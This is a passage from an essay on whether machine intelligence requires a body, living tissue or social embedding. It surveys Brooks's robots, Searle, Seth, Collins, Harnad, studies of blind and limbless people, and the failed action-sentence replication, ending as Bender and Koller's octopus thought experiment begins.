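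The claim that the body helps to cause thinking, for instance by providing experiences to think about, is easily confused with the claim that the body is *part* of thinking. Penny makes the second claim about handwriting. He thinks nobody can meaningfully discuss it without mentioning hands, eyes, pencil, paper, table and light, which in his view together make up the "cognitive act".

The philosophers Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object that something can be closely connected to a process without being part of it. A mathematician's heart keeps her brain working, but her heartbeat isn't a step in her proof. Penny would presumably answer that a hand, unlike a heart, guides the writing from moment to moment. That shows a closer connection, but it doesn't settle whether the hand is part of the thinking or a tool the brain uses.

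If the body only helps to cause thinking, software might get the same help from another source, such as text written by people with bodies. If the body is part of human thinking, software lacks that part however well it performs. But that would be a fact about human thinking, and other kinds of intelligence might work differently, just as aircraft fly without flapping their wings. To conclude that software can't be intelligent, an enactivist also has to show that every kind of intelligence must work as ours does.

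Beaulieu and Kriegman argue that intelligence requires having something at stake, and that ordinary robots fail this test as badly as chatbots do. A phone whose battery runs out works again once someone charges it, so it has no reason of its own to look for power. An organism that runs out of energy dies, and everything it senses and does has developed under that threat. Their criterion is whether a system maintains itself, so they allow that a program unable to move through space could be more embodied than a walking, talking robot.

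Their most interesting evidence is an old experiment by the British cybernetics researcher Gordon Pask. He grew metal circuits in a chemical solution and gave energy only to those whose output responded usefully to sound. The circuits became sensitive to sound, though nobody had designed that ability into them. However, Pask chose what to reward, and a new sense is a long way from general intelligence. Self-maintenance doesn't guarantee intellectual ability, since bacteria maintain themselves but can't do algebra. It may be necessary for having needs or caring about anything, but at least some intellectual abilities don't depend on it, since LLMs can do algebra without maintaining themselves.

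### What the layered robots delivered

Brooks's approach produced useful machines. Genghis, a six-legged robot 35 centimetres long, used 57 very simple programs to walk over rough ground. Its layers of control made it stand, then walk, then adjust to obstacles and slopes, and no layer calculated a path for its body.

In 1990 Brooks co-founded iRobot, which began selling the Roomba vacuum cleaner in 2002. Early models cleaned without a map by following walls, turning when they bumped into things and crossing the floor repeatedly until they had covered most of it. From 2015 some models built maps of the home. The company's PackBot, which searched caves in Afghanistan and inspected suspected bombs, is weaker evidence for Brooks's approach because a soldier usually steered it by remote control.

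### Why reflexes did not grow into reasoning

The most ambitious robot built purely in this style was Herbert, which Brooks's student Jonathan Connell programmed to find and collect drink cans in offices. Gat found no record of Herbert completing the whole task without a mistake. He wrote in 1998 that no subsumption robot had matched its abilities since, and he called this an apparent "capability ceiling".

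Part of the trouble was that higher layers interfered with the inner workings of lower ones, so a small change near the bottom could force engineers to redesign everything above it. Higher layers also sometimes took control when they shouldn't have. And the world is not always a good substitute for memory. If a sonar pulse bounces off a wall at an angle, the robot may not detect the wall, and without a memory of it, may drive into it. Two situations can also look the same but call for different actions, as when a robot in a doorway could be entering or leaving.

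Gat contrasts Herbert with Tooth, a small robot from 1989 that collected foam cups. Its higher layers sent advice to the lower ones instead of replacing their signals. Tooth ran dozens of trials without failing, although Gat admits its task was much easier than Herbert's. But giving Tooth a different job required rewriting its program.

At about the same time, at least three groups, including Connell's, independently arrived at the same solution. They kept fast reflexes at the bottom, put a slow planner at the top, and added a middle layer that selected which reflexes to use and kept a record of what had happened. This brought back the kind of planning Shakey did, but the robot no longer had to stand still while it planned.

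The philosopher David Kirsh saw a deeper problem early on, in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?* (1991). He took Brooks to be claiming that 97% of human activity needs no concepts. Kirsh agreed that people can do a surprising amount just by looking at the right thing at the right time. Someone doing a jigsaw puzzle, for instance, mostly searches for a piece that fits and doesn't need to reason much.

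Concepts make it possible to recombine ideas. A reflex can make a robot's hand move when its camera detects a patch of red. Someone who has the *concept* of red can recognise it in apples and paint, and can imagine a white door painted red. Adding reflexes gives a robot more responses to what is in front of it, but no obvious way to think about what isn't there. Kirsh also denied that using concepts must be slow, arguing that a speaker chooses among dozens of words in a fraction of a second.

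Kirsh pointed out that nobody had shown how layers of reflexes would lead to reasoning, but he didn't prove that they never could. Nobody has shown how in the thirty-five years since. LLMs learned from text to combine ideas as reasoning requires, without building on reflexes.

### Cog, and promises about bodies

Around 1990 Brooks argued that evolution took far longer to produce creatures that could move and react than to add language and reasoning, so the later abilities must be quite simple once the earlier ones exist. His argument resembles the first-step fallacy that Dreyfus had found in symbolic AI, because Brooks treated insect-like robots as the first part of a path to human thought and assumed that the hardest part was already over.

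In 1993 his group at MIT began to build Cog, a humanoid robot with a head, a torso and two arms. They hoped it would learn from people somewhat as an infant does, and build on its bodily experience to handle increasingly abstract tasks. When Gat wrote about the project, he said it had no results yet. Cog did learn to reach for things it saw, and it could turn a crank and play with a Slinky. It never approached the language or reasoning of a small child, and it later went to the MIT Museum.

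Cog had slow computers and crude sensors by today's standards, so its failure doesn't show that a robot could never learn this way. But defenders of symbolic AI could say the same of their programs from the 1960s, so anyone who counts the failure of those programs against disembodied AI should also count Cog's failure against the embodied approach.

Supporters of embodiment also underestimated rival approaches. In Robohub's *From disembodied bytes to robots that think and act like humans* (2014), the cognitive scientist Colin Allen wrote that ordinary conversation had proved especially hard for computers, partly because so much of it draws on knowledge of being in a physical place. To him, purely verbal systems seemed "destined" to have an alien kind of intelligence. Within nine years, LLMs could hold an ordinary conversation, though people may still find them alien in some ways.

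In his 1991 essay, Moravec complained that each new fad in AI produced "simple showcase demonstrations" and then got stuck on real problems. He himself predicted that general-purpose robots would arrive between 2000 and 2010, and that they would clean bathrooms and cook gourmet meals from fresh ingredients. He expected robots that learned from reward and punishment by 2020, robots that practised in simulation by 2030, and robots that reasoned about the world with most of a person's abilities by 2040.

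Engineers now train many robots in simulation, so that part of the forecast was right, but the general-purpose household robot is well over a decade late. Moravec expected reasoning programs to get their knowledge of cups, knives and countertops from the simulators inside robots. LLMs instead learned much of it from text, before any robot could reliably cook dinner in an unfamiliar kitchen.

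## Does intelligence need a living brain or a society?

Roboticists focused on software's lack of sensing and movement. Some other critics think a mind needs living tissue, so even a robot with an excellent body would only imitate a mind. Others think a mind needs social embedding, which is membership in a community whose shared practices and language give words and actions their meaning. A machine could meet either of these requirements without meeting the other.

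### The Chinese room

The philosopher John Searle made the best-known case against software minds in 1980. Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined sitting in a room with boxes of Chinese characters and a rulebook in English. People outside push questions in Chinese under the door. He uses the rulebook to choose which characters to send back, going only by their shapes, and the rules are so good that his answers read like a native speaker's. He still doesn't know what any of it means. A computer running a program also handles symbols only by their form, so Searle concluded that running a program can't be enough for understanding.

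A common reply is that Searle is only one part of the system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. He would then be the whole system, he argued, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

But nobody could memorise such a rulebook, and people find the story convincing partly because they picture a manageable one. An LLM with 100 billion connections does roughly 200 billion additions and multiplications for each word, or part of a word, that it produces. A person doing one per second without stopping would need more than 6,000 years per word. Intuition is a poor guide to what a process of that size would understand. This weakens Searle's argument, though it doesn't show that an LLM understands anything.

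Searle thought that brains produce minds through their biology, and that another machine could produce one too if it had the same causal powers. He thought a program that only simulated those powers would not have them.

Searle also assumed from the start that the room's answers were as good as a Chinese speaker's. Even if his argument is right, it gives no reason to expect software to fail at any task, so it can't explain why human-level AI has taken longer than the field's founders promised.

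### Seth on life and feeling

The neuroscientist Anil Seth, in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, separates intelligence from consciousness. Intelligence is mainly about doing things, such as solving a crossword or handling a tricky family situation, while consciousness is about whether it feels like anything to be a particular creature or machine. Seth grants that today's AI systems are "arguably already intelligent, at least in some ways", and he expects them to get smarter, but he doubts that ordinary digital computers can be conscious.

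One of his reasons is that people can move software from one computer to another, but a brain has no clean division between what it does and what it is made of. Some neurons, for example, apparently fire to clear waste products from their own metabolism. Brains also depend on time. An algorithm stays the same whether a microsecond or a million years passes between two steps, but a living cell has to keep working against decay.

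Seth then suggests that feeling might arise from the brain's main function, which is to keep its body alive. The brain does this partly by predicting and controlling things such as heart rate and blood oxygen. In his view, emotions and moods are how this regulation feels from the inside, as things go well or badly for the body. If so, a system with no life to maintain might have no feelings. Seth admits that he has no "knock-down argument" and that his view is in the minority.

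Like Searle, Seth argues that simulating a process is different from producing it. A simulated rainstorm makes nothing wet. But he allows an exception for processes that are themselves computations. A simulated calculator, for instance, gives real sums. Much intellectual work is like arithmetic in this way, since a valid proof is valid whatever produced it. A computer might therefore produce real proofs even if it could only simulate feelings.

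One could object that Seth defines intelligence too narrowly. The New Atlantis' *Can Machines Have Common Sense?* argues that definitions based on achieving objectives leave out how people decide which objectives matter, as well as things people do for their own sake, such as forming friendships. If intelligence includes caring about one's goals, Seth's argument bears on intelligence too. But claims about human-level AI usually concern what work a system can do, and a system might do the work without caring about it.

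### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

Functionalists hold that a state counts as mental because of the role it plays, not the material it is made of. On this view, pain is the state that injury usually causes and that makes a creature wince and protect itself. A state in a silicon chip that played that whole role would also be pain. Seth's arguments leave room for this view but target computational functionalism, the narrower view that carrying out the right computation is enough.

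The philosopher David Chalmers uses a thought experiment to argue that silicon can support a mind. A surgeon replaces one of a patient's neurons with a chip that responds to every input exactly as the neuron would have. The patient notices nothing. The surgeon replaces the remaining neurons in the same way, and the patient still talks and behaves as before. If consciousness disappeared along the way, it either vanished when a single neuron was replaced or faded gradually while the patient went on sincerely describing vivid colours and pains. Chalmers finds both possibilities implausible and concludes that the silicon brain would be conscious.

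Seth replies that the argument "fails at its first hurdle" because no chip could perfectly replace a neuron. A chip would need its own metabolism to replace a neuron that fires to clear its own waste.

A functionalist can answer that the chip has to preserve only what matters to the mind. Cochlear implants stimulate the hearing nerve in place of damaged sensory cells, and many deaf people understand speech with them even though the signal is crude. But these implants replace part of the ear, and nobody knows which details of neurons matter to consciousness. The thought experiment is a good reason to believe in silicon minds only if good enough replacements for neurons are possible.

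This dispute matters much less for intelligence. If the chips preserve the patient's behaviour, the patient can still do a job and argue about philosophy, whether or not the patient still has feelings. If no chip can preserve that behaviour, engineers can't copy a brain in silicon, but LLM developers never tried to copy one.

### An argument from mathematics

Jobst Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and the philosopher Barry Smith do argue that software can't have general intelligence. Their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022) rests on an argument that runs roughly as follows:

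1. A computer can only carry out mathematical models.
2. Human intelligence comes from a complex system, whose parts keep changing how they affect one another and whose behaviour depends on its surroundings.
3. Nobody can model such a system accurately enough to reproduce what it does.
4. So no computer can match human intelligence.

The third step is plausible if it is about predicting a particular brain. Forecasters can't predict the weather on a given afternoon six months from now, and a brain is even more complicated. But matching what a brain achieves doesn't require predicting it. A chess program can beat a champion without predicting the champion's next move. The conclusion follows only if some human abilities can't be matched without predicting a brain, and Landgrebe and Smith need to show which ones.

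In a 2019 paper, Landgrebe and Smith argued that, for mathematical reasons, no machine could master human dialogue in its full generality. LLMs now converse fluently on almost any subject. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that this still isn't full generality, but that reply is weak unless they can say in advance which conversations machines will remain unable to have.

Their better argument is that machine learning works best when new cases resemble old ones, but people keep creating unprecedented situations. No collection of past conversations can therefore represent all future ones. This is a good reason to test AI on unfamiliar problems, but people face the same difficulty because they also have only the past to learn from.

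### Knowledge that belongs to a group

Harry Collins, the sociologist who thinks a machine could get by with a minimal body, argues instead that people learn how to cope with new situations from those around them. He told the interviewer Justin Richards, in *Artifictional intelligence*, that human intelligence is "essentially collective" and that AI builders are wrong to try to reproduce the brain. In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, Collins (2024) compares a person to a thermometer in a liquid. A person's fluency in a language or trade depends on the society they live in, just as the thermometer's reading depends on the liquid.

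Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, give an example from the early days of a type of gas laser. Scientists who worked only from a circuit diagram would naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, and the laser would not work. Those who had spent time with a successful group copied its habit of mounting the capacitor upside down, just above the electrode. This kept the connecting wire short, which turned out to be essential. Scientists could follow the habit without knowing why it worked, and people wrote the reason down only later.

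Collins has studied gravitational wave physicists since 1972. He never did the physics, but he learned to talk about it well enough to pass as a physicist in two "imitation games", in which members of a group question an outsider and try to detect the pretence. He calls this interactional expertise, the ability to understand a practice through its language without being able to do it. Managers of large scientific projects need it because they can't do every specialist's job. However, talking about a physical skill such as riding a bicycle isn't enough to learn it.

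In *Interactional Expertise and Embodiment*, Collins (2016) concludes from cases like these that language is at least as important as bodily practice for understanding the world. He finds the idea of a socialised agent without a body interesting, but calls a human with a body and no socialisation "unimaginable".

Collins's own success is weaker evidence about machines, because he already had a body and an ordinary upbringing when he met the physicists. It shows that someone can understand a practice without taking part in it, but not that someone could understand it without ever having done anything physical. In *On interactional expertise*, Selinger and Mix (2004) made the related complaint that Collins misunderstood what embodiment is.

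### The dispute over Madeleine

Madeleine, a woman the neurologist Oliver Sacks describes in *The man who mistook his wife for a hat* (Sacks, 1987), seemed to offer a better test. She was sixty when they met. She had been blind from birth and had cerebral palsy, and her family had always looked after her. She could not read Braille, and she called her hands "useless godforsaken lumps of dough". But she had listened to recorded books and to people reading aloud all her life, and Sacks found her eloquent, well read and exceptionally intelligent.

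Doug Lenat, who led the Cyc project, used Madeleine's case against Dreyfus's claim that a computer needs a body. He argued that if she had acquired common sense through language, a computer could too. Dreyfus (1992) replied that Madeleine was "certainly not like a computer". She had physical and emotional feelings, a body that other people could move around, and a lifetime of practice in dealing with them. These might have allowed her to make sense of the books.

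Sacks's account partly supports both sides. Madeleine's hands could feel touch, pain and temperature, but she couldn't identify anything he put in them, apparently because she had never used them to explore. He asked the nurses to leave her food slightly out of reach. One day she grew impatient, reached out and found a bagel. At first she had to work out what each object was from its features, such as a fork's long, flat shape and sharp prongs. Soon she recognised things at once, and within a year she was known locally as a sculptor.

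She was therefore highly intelligent before she had explored anything with her hands, which is strong evidence that intelligence doesn't require such exploration. What she had learned from language even helped her identify objects by touch. But using her hands gave her a kind of immediate recognition that she hadn't gained from sixty years of listening. Sacks then treated a man with similar disabilities and mild intellectual impairment, who also learned to use his hands within a year. Sacks concluded that the skill depended on use, not intelligence.

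Collins at first sided with Lenat, but in *Interactional Imogen* (2020) called that support "over-hasty", because people were using the word "body" to mean three different things.

| Kind of body | What Collins means by it | Did Madeleine have one? | Does a computer without sensors have one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | One person's own limbs and physical abilities | Yes, but she could do little with it | No |
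| Species | The typical body with which a species' brain and language evolved | Yes | No |
| Generalised | Basic senses, including a sense of movement and of up and down | Yes | No |

Collins still thinks Dreyfus was wrong about the individual body. Madeleine could learn from people who walked, cooked and used tools, because these activities had shaped the language she shared with them. But she also had a human brain, which had evolved along with human bodies. Cats and dogs grow up in human families and never learn to talk, so living in a society isn't enough without the right kind of brain.

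In 2020 Collins left open whether engineers could build such a brain without a body, and whether a machine would also need a generalised body. The philosopher Evan Selinger had argued the point about basic senses in *Interactional expertise and embodiment* (Selinger, Dreyfus and Collins, 2007). LLMs have since become fluent without any of the three bodies. They are a better test of Lenat's claim than Madeleine was, because sensation in the hands can't explain their fluency. But their fluency doesn't show that software can acquire everything Madeleine knew.

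In *What's Stopping Us Achieving Artificial General Intelligence?*, Efimov, Dubrovsky and Matveev describe a Soviet experiment in which four deaf-blind students graduated from Moscow State University. All four had learned to speak before they lost their sight and hearing, and each still had some sight or hearing left. Officials nevertheless claimed that the students had been deaf and blind from birth and had shown no sign of a mind until teachers formed one through social training. The experiment is some evidence of what good teaching can do, but it doesn't show that society can create a mind from nothing.

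### Plans, photocopiers and being in the world

The anthropologist Lucy Suchman studied a smaller failure of social understanding at Xerox's research centre in California. Her book *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987) describes filming pairs of people using a large photocopier with a computerised help system. Its designers had written a plan for each copying job, and the program displayed the next instruction when its sensors registered the expected action.

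The two people could see each other's puzzled looks and hear each other's guesses. The program registered only things like a button press or an open cover. If users misunderstood an instruction but happened to do something the plan allowed, the program moved on, and they could get far into the task before realising anything was wrong.

Suchman concluded that people use plans as a resource and work out the details as they go, often with help from others. Plans don't control action in the way AI researchers had supposed. A canoeist may plan a route through rapids, but once in the water, she relies on her skill and responds to the current. The plan helps her reach a good position for using that skill.

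This was a strong objection to programs that planned every step before acting. LLM agents can change their plans after each result, so part of the objection doesn't apply to them. But an LLM helping someone fix a photocopier still has only the information that the person types or a camera captures. Better access to the situation would help, and that doesn't obviously require a body.

In 2020 the philosopher Ragnar Fjelland went further, arguing that human-level AI is impossible in principle because computers are not "in the world". By this he meant that they have no childhood, belong to no culture and do not learn about causes by acting among things and people. He also denied that neural networks had made Dreyfus's critique obsolete.

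Fjelland may be right that people acquire general intelligence this way, but he would need a further argument to show that it is the only way. An agent that writes software, runs it and fixes the errors also acts and learns from the results. Its world is narrower than a child's, so his objection is more convincing for raising a family than for programming.

### Do LLMs belong to a society?

Collins thinks LLMs come nearer to human socialisation than any earlier kind of AI, because they learn from a society's language. But in the 2024 paper he argues that they start too late. Children first learn to speak in a small, trusting group that always calls the same thing by the same name. Collins speculates that this is how children acquire the idea of truth. An LLM instead starts with the written record, where sound science and conspiracy theories appear side by side.

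Collins imagines a newborn baby who can read and has only the internet for guidance. He thinks the baby would form no stable picture of the world, even if it were conscious. Developers therefore have to correct LLMs afterwards by having people rate answers and label harmful text, which Collins calls retrospective socialisation. Parents correct children too, but he thinks children can make sense of the corrections because they already have a grasp of truth and consistency.

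As evidence, Collins reports that ChatGPT once listed six books he had supposedly written. One did not seem to exist, and two were altered titles of books by other people. A referee tried a later version, did not get the same errors and called the paper outdated. Collins answered that correcting one example wouldn't remove the tendency to invent things. He also wrote that if critics like him are proved wrong, "we will all have learned something".

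*More problems of large language models*, a follow-up to that paper, sorts the failures into thirteen kinds and traces them mainly to where LLMs get their information. But it counts six of the thirteen as simple technical mistakes. Engineers might correct those without giving a model anything like a human childhood.

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025) takes a different social view. It calls the debate over whether models are intelligent agents "fundamentally misconceived" and compares models with markets and state bureaucracies, which also reorganise information that many people have produced. The comparison is a good description of how models use a society's work, but it doesn't rule out that they are also agents, since a librarian both organises other people's knowledge and acts on it.

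Collins and the computer scientist Simon Thorne tested the social argument with a variation on the Monty Hall problem. In the standard version, a car is in one of three boxes and goats are in the other two. A contestant chooses box A, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens box C and reveals a goat. Box A still has a one-in-three chance of holding the car, so the contestant should switch to box B, which has a two-in-three chance.

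In April 2025, 20 LLMs were given a version of the Monty Hall problem in which the players were survivors of an apocalypse, and were asked whether the contestant should switch boxes. All 20 said yes. Ten people who explained their answers all considered that a survivor might prefer a goat. For someone who wants a goat, staying with box A, the original choice, is better than switching to B, the other closed box. One person sensibly proposed switching to the open box, where the goat was already visible.

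Collins and Thorne infer that LLMs reproduce answers people have already written down and fail when a question is really new. In 2023, ChatGPT recommended switching in a version of the Monty Hall problem where the boxes had glass doors and the contestant could see the car. Later versions of ChatGPT got this right, and Collins and Thorne think this is because people had since discussed the glass doors online or developers had added a correction.

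The contrast between people and LLMs is striking, but less clean than the figures of twenty and ten suggest. Collins and Thorne received fourteen human replies and left out four, including a bare "yes" and "no". Two of the ten people they kept got the probabilities wrong. The test also measured whether a model would mention that survivors might want goats, not whether it could work this out when asked what they needed.

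Another result does not fit their explanation well. Collins invented a version with solid doors in which the goats defecated on their way into the boxes, leaving a trail that showed where they were. ChatGPT handled it perfectly, and Collins and Thorne admit that how it did so "remains a puzzle". Their published apocalypse question can't settle the matter now either, because they expect models to learn the answer from discussion of their paper, so researchers would need a new question for each test.

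AI's solutions to famous open problems in mathematics are harder still to explain as retrieval, since the proofs were not in the written record. Collins and Thorne allow for machine contributions in what they call hypernormal science, where researchers agree so completely on methods that progress consists of solving well-defined puzzles. Mathematicians agree on what counts as a proof, but finding one can require new ideas, so this exception allows for a good deal of intelligence.

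The best reply to the social argument comes from Collins's own theory. He holds that the human brain mostly extracts knowledge from the groups around it. If people are intelligent even though they get most of their knowledge from society, an LLM's dependence on society doesn't by itself show that the intelligence belongs only to the humans. Collins and Thorne mention that human understanding may also grow by absorbing what others say, but they decline to discuss it. Collins also wrote in 2020 that people can pick up practical understanding from "the un-explicated relationship of words and silences" in a group's language. LLMs also learn from relationships between words, but not from unrecorded conversations.

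Those conversations matter in science. When Collins sent gravitational wave physicists a professional-looking paper that attacked their methods, they quickly judged it not worth pursuing. Some of their reasons, such as the author's thin record, can be traced in print. Others came from years of talk about which ideas deserve attention. Models can now process speech, so they are absent from these conversations mostly because nobody has included them.

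LLMs already take some part in social life. People argue with them, act on their advice and correct them, and developers use some of this feedback in training. But colleagues also have to trust one another, and Collins suggested in 2020 that a non-living machine might never be worthy of trust. If so, that would be a good reason not to take its word for an observation nobody else has made, though trust matters much less for a proof that others can check.

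Collins and Thorne imagine placing an LLM among the gravitational wave physicists to learn from their conversations, as Collins did. They think that, like Collins, it would still lack the broader apprenticeship in physics. If it nevertheless came to share the physicists' unwritten judgements about new ideas, it would have learned them from a community without a body like theirs.

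## Can meaning be learned without senses or movement?

An LLM that listened to physicists talk would still be learning words from other words. Some critics think this can never give a word its meaning, however good the conversation is. The psychologist Stevan Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem.

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), Harnad imagines someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each entry explains one meaningless string of characters with others, so the learner can keep looking up strings without finding out what any of them means. Harnad considers the task difficult but not hopeless for someone learning Chinese as a second language, since codebreakers have deciphered ancient scripts. They already spoke a language and knew the sort of thing people write about. He thinks the task is impossible for someone learning Chinese as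 a first language, and that a purely symbolic program is in the same position.

Harnad presented his problem as a version of Searle's Chinese room, but *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out that Searle was attacking neural networks as well, while Harnad's target was only symbolic AI. Harnad also thought engineers could solve the problem, roughly as follows:

1. The learner's senses produce something like an image of each horse it meets, so it can tell one horse from another.
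2. The learner finds the features that distinguish horses from donkeys and everything else, and attaches the name "horse" to them. Harnad suggested that a neural network could do this.
3. Once "horse" and "stripes" both have such a link, definitions can add new words. Someone who knows that a zebra is a horse with stripes can recognise one at first sight.

On this account, most words can get their meaning from other words. *Hidden Structure and Function in the Lexicon* (2013) reports that a person who has learned about a tenth of the words in a dictionary without definitions can learn the rest from definitions, and that some sets half that size also work. The words in these smaller sets tend to be more concrete than the others, and people learn them earlier in life.

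Harnad's argument leaves open whether the body is one source of meaning among several, the usual source for people, or a source that every mind needs. Only the last possibility is a problem for disembodied AI. Harnad also bases his solution on the senses and says little about movement. Researchers who think a learner must also move have often cited an experiment on kittens.

### The kitten carousel

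In 1963 Richard Held and Alan Hein raised kittens in the dark and then put them in pairs in a lit carousel for three hours a day. One kitten walked around in a harness and pulled the other in a small carriage, so both saw much the same things but only one controlled the movement. Held and Hein then tested the kittens on a "visual cliff", a sheet of glass with a surface just below it on one side and an apparent drop on the other. The walking kittens avoided the drop, but the carried kittens did not seem to distinguish the two sides.

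Colarossi's 2013 essay, *Focusing On The Brain, Ignoring the Body*, draws a very strong conclusion from this, arguing that AI is "doomed to failure" without a lived body. He quotes a popular science book's claim that a kitten carried everywhere would be "effectively blind for life". Held and Hein's own paper contradicts that claim, since the carried kittens passed the tests after moving about freely in a lit room for 48 hours.

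A follow-up experiment ruled out the possibility that the carried kittens were too frightened to react. The researchers covered one eye at a time, so that each kitten walked while using one eye and was carried while using the other. Each kitten later avoided the drop when it used the eye it had walked with, but not when it used the other.

But later researchers had trouble repeating the original result. Bermejo, Hüg and Di Paolo (2020), in *Rediscovering Richard Held*, describe a study that tested whether carried kittens were just paying less attention. Some of the kittens could not walk but watched toy cars race round a track. Others drove a go-cart by lifting their heads to press a switch. Both groups learned to see depth, while kittens with similar exposure to light but less to interest them did not. Bermejo and colleagues add that the kittens watching the cars were not wholly passive,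 because they could move their heads and had something to follow.

Held's experiments on people had a similar history. He asked volunteers to wear prisms that shifted everything they saw to one side. The volunteers learned to correct for the shift if they moved their own hands or walked, but not if an experimenter moved their hands or pushed them in a wheelchair. Other laboratories then found that people could adapt when someone else moved them, or even without moving at all.

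Moving under one's own power is therefore a good way to learn to see, but probably not the only one. The kitten experiments tested depth perception and coordination, so they are weak evidence about language, such as whether a program can connect the word "horse" with horses.

### What people born blind know about colour

People who have been blind from birth know much more about colour than the philosopher John Locke expected. He thought a blind person could learn to call marigolds yellow and still believe that "yellow" was a texture. People born blind judge orange and red to be similar to each other and different from blue and green. National Eye Institute (2021) describes a study in which they also understood that two bananas are likely to be the same colour, and why. Barratt, reporting on the same study, says they could extend this understanding to completely new objects.

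One explanation is that blind people remember what sighted people tell them. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, tested this with 20 people born blind and two groups of sighted people. Participants sorted cards naming 30 animals into piles by shape, skin texture and colour. The researchers also measured how easily sighted people could describe each feature, based on how few words they used and how much they agreed on them.

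| Feature | Match between blind and sighted groups' piles (1 is perfect) | How easily sighted people put it into words (higher is easier) |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.47 |

Blind people did worst on colour. If they had mainly remembered descriptions, they should have done best on it, because colour is the easiest feature to describe. Kim and colleagues concluded that blind people were working out what animals look like from what kind of animal each one is and where it lives. For example, they treated bats as having the skin of a mammal and the shape of a bird. This works badly for colour, since knowing that swans, crows and flamingos are birds doesn't help anyone guess that swans are white, crows are black and flamingos are pink.

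Even on shape, texture and size, the blind participants missed some details. Only the sighted participants put hippos, rhinos, elephants and pigs in a separate pile for their skin. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* reports that both groups ranked elephants as larger than cows, but only the sighted group ranked bears as larger than cows. *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences*, a 2025 study in which people mimed words and listed their features, also found a lot of shared knowledge, with differences in detail that were largest for animals.

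A defender of embodiment could reply that blind people understand words about sight through their other senses. Ostarek and Bottini (2021) take this reply seriously in *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment*. Things that glimmer are often smooth, and staring takes effort, so a blind person could understand "glimmer" and "stare" partly through touch and muscular effort. Locke mentioned a blind man who thought scarlet was like the sound of a trumpet.

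Colour is the best test of this reply, because nobody can feel or hear it. Ostarek and Bottini describe brain scans of people judging how similar colours are. A visual area responded to the similarity in sighted people, while areas associated with language did so in blind people. Scans can't show that a brain area produces the judgements, but these suggest that blind people store colour as abstract knowledge rather than as imagined sounds or textures.

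Language also conveys some sensory associations. Sighted people tend to think that red is heavier than yellow. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, found that people blind from early life think so too, though less strongly. They could have learned part of the association from how people talk, and sight apparently strengthens it.

These studies are good evidence that people can learn much of a word's meaning without the sense it relates to. They can't show that someone could learn meaning with no senses at all, because every participant could hear and touch. So could Madeleine, whose case Lenat and Dreyfus argued over.

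### Understanding movements one can't make

According to a popular theory, people understand an action by imitating it in the part of the brain that controls their own movements. If this imitation were essential, people born without arms would have trouble understanding what hands do.

*Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions* reports that people born without upper limbs recognise mimed hand actions as efficiently as anyone else. It also reports that mentally imitating an action helps people recognise it in difficult conditions. *Efficient recognition of facial expressions does not require motor simulation* similarly reports that some people whose faces have been paralysed since birth recognise other people's expressions efficiently. The study acknowledges that they may have developed unusually good visual skills to compensate,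 and that people who can move their faces might still use imitation.

The evidence from pictures of hands is more mixed. In a common test, people see a drawing of a hand at some angle and decide whether it is a left or right hand. They take longer when the position would be awkward for their own hand, so researchers assumed they were imagining the movement. But *Effect of biomechanical constraints in the hand laterality judgment task* describes a man born without arms who was as fast and accurate as other people and also slowed down at the awkward positions, though he can't have been using memories of moving his hands. However, Maimon-Mor, Schone and colleagues (2020) found in *Motor control drives visual bodily judgements* that people born with one hand made more errors than both people with two hands and people who had lost a hand later.

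Ostarek and Bottini point out that someone who has never had arms has still watched other people use theirs. In brain scans of people thinking about actions, the areas that respond most consistently process visual motion rather than control muscles. Seeing actions may therefore contribute more to understanding them than performing them does, even for people with working limbs.

Parkinson's disease, which impairs movement, provides another test. Many studies have reported that people with the disease have particular trouble with words for actions, but many of them compared verbs with nouns, which differ in other ways as well. A later preregistered study with more carefully matched sentences found no such deficit.

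### The effect that eighteen laboratories could not find

For many years, one of the best-known experimental findings in favour of embodied language was the action-sentence compatibility effect, which Arthur Glenberg and Michael Kaschak reported in 2002. Participants judged whether sentences made sense, and answered "yes" by moving a hand either towards or away from their bodies. Some sentences described movement towards the reader ("Art handed you the pen") and others movement away ("You handed the pen to Art"). People responded faster when their hand moved in the direction the sentence described. In the first experiment, which had 35 participants, the effect was 155 milliseconds, and responses took about 1.8 seconds on average. Glenberg and Kaschak proposed that people understand such a sentence by simulating the action, and that the simulation prepares them to make the matching movement.

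Morey, Kaschak and colleagues (2021), in *A pre-registered, multi-lab non-replication of the action-sentence compatibility effect (ACE)*, repeated a version of the experiment in 18 laboratories and analysed data from 1,278 people. They published their plan in advance, including how small an effect they would regard as negligible. None of the laboratories found a reliable effect. Among native English speakers, the average effect was close to zero and very unlikely to be more than about 12 milliseconds in either direction. Glenberg and Kaschak were both authors.

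*Embodied Processing at Six Linguistic Granularity Levels* defends the effect by suggesting that opposite responses might cancel out in the average. In almost every laboratory, the individual results formed two clusters, one of people who were faster when the directions matched and one of people who were slower. This explanation is worth testing, but the experiment can't support the theory until someone can predict who will speed up and who will slow down, because until then the theory fits either result.

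Morey and colleagues reasonably caution that their result undermines one kind of experiment, not the whole research programme, since brain scans and other behavioural tests also link language to movement. But Ostarek and Bottini raise a problem that would remain even if the effect had replicated. People might be faster because the sentence and the movement both call up the abstract idea "towards me", without any simulation. Many experiments in this field have the same weakness, because both theories predict the result.

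### An octopus on the telegraph line

In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller updated Harnad's problem for language models. They imagined two English speakers stranded on separate islands, who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is excellent at spotting patterns and eventually learns to predict how each person will reply. One day it cuts the cable and begins replying to one of them while posing as the other.

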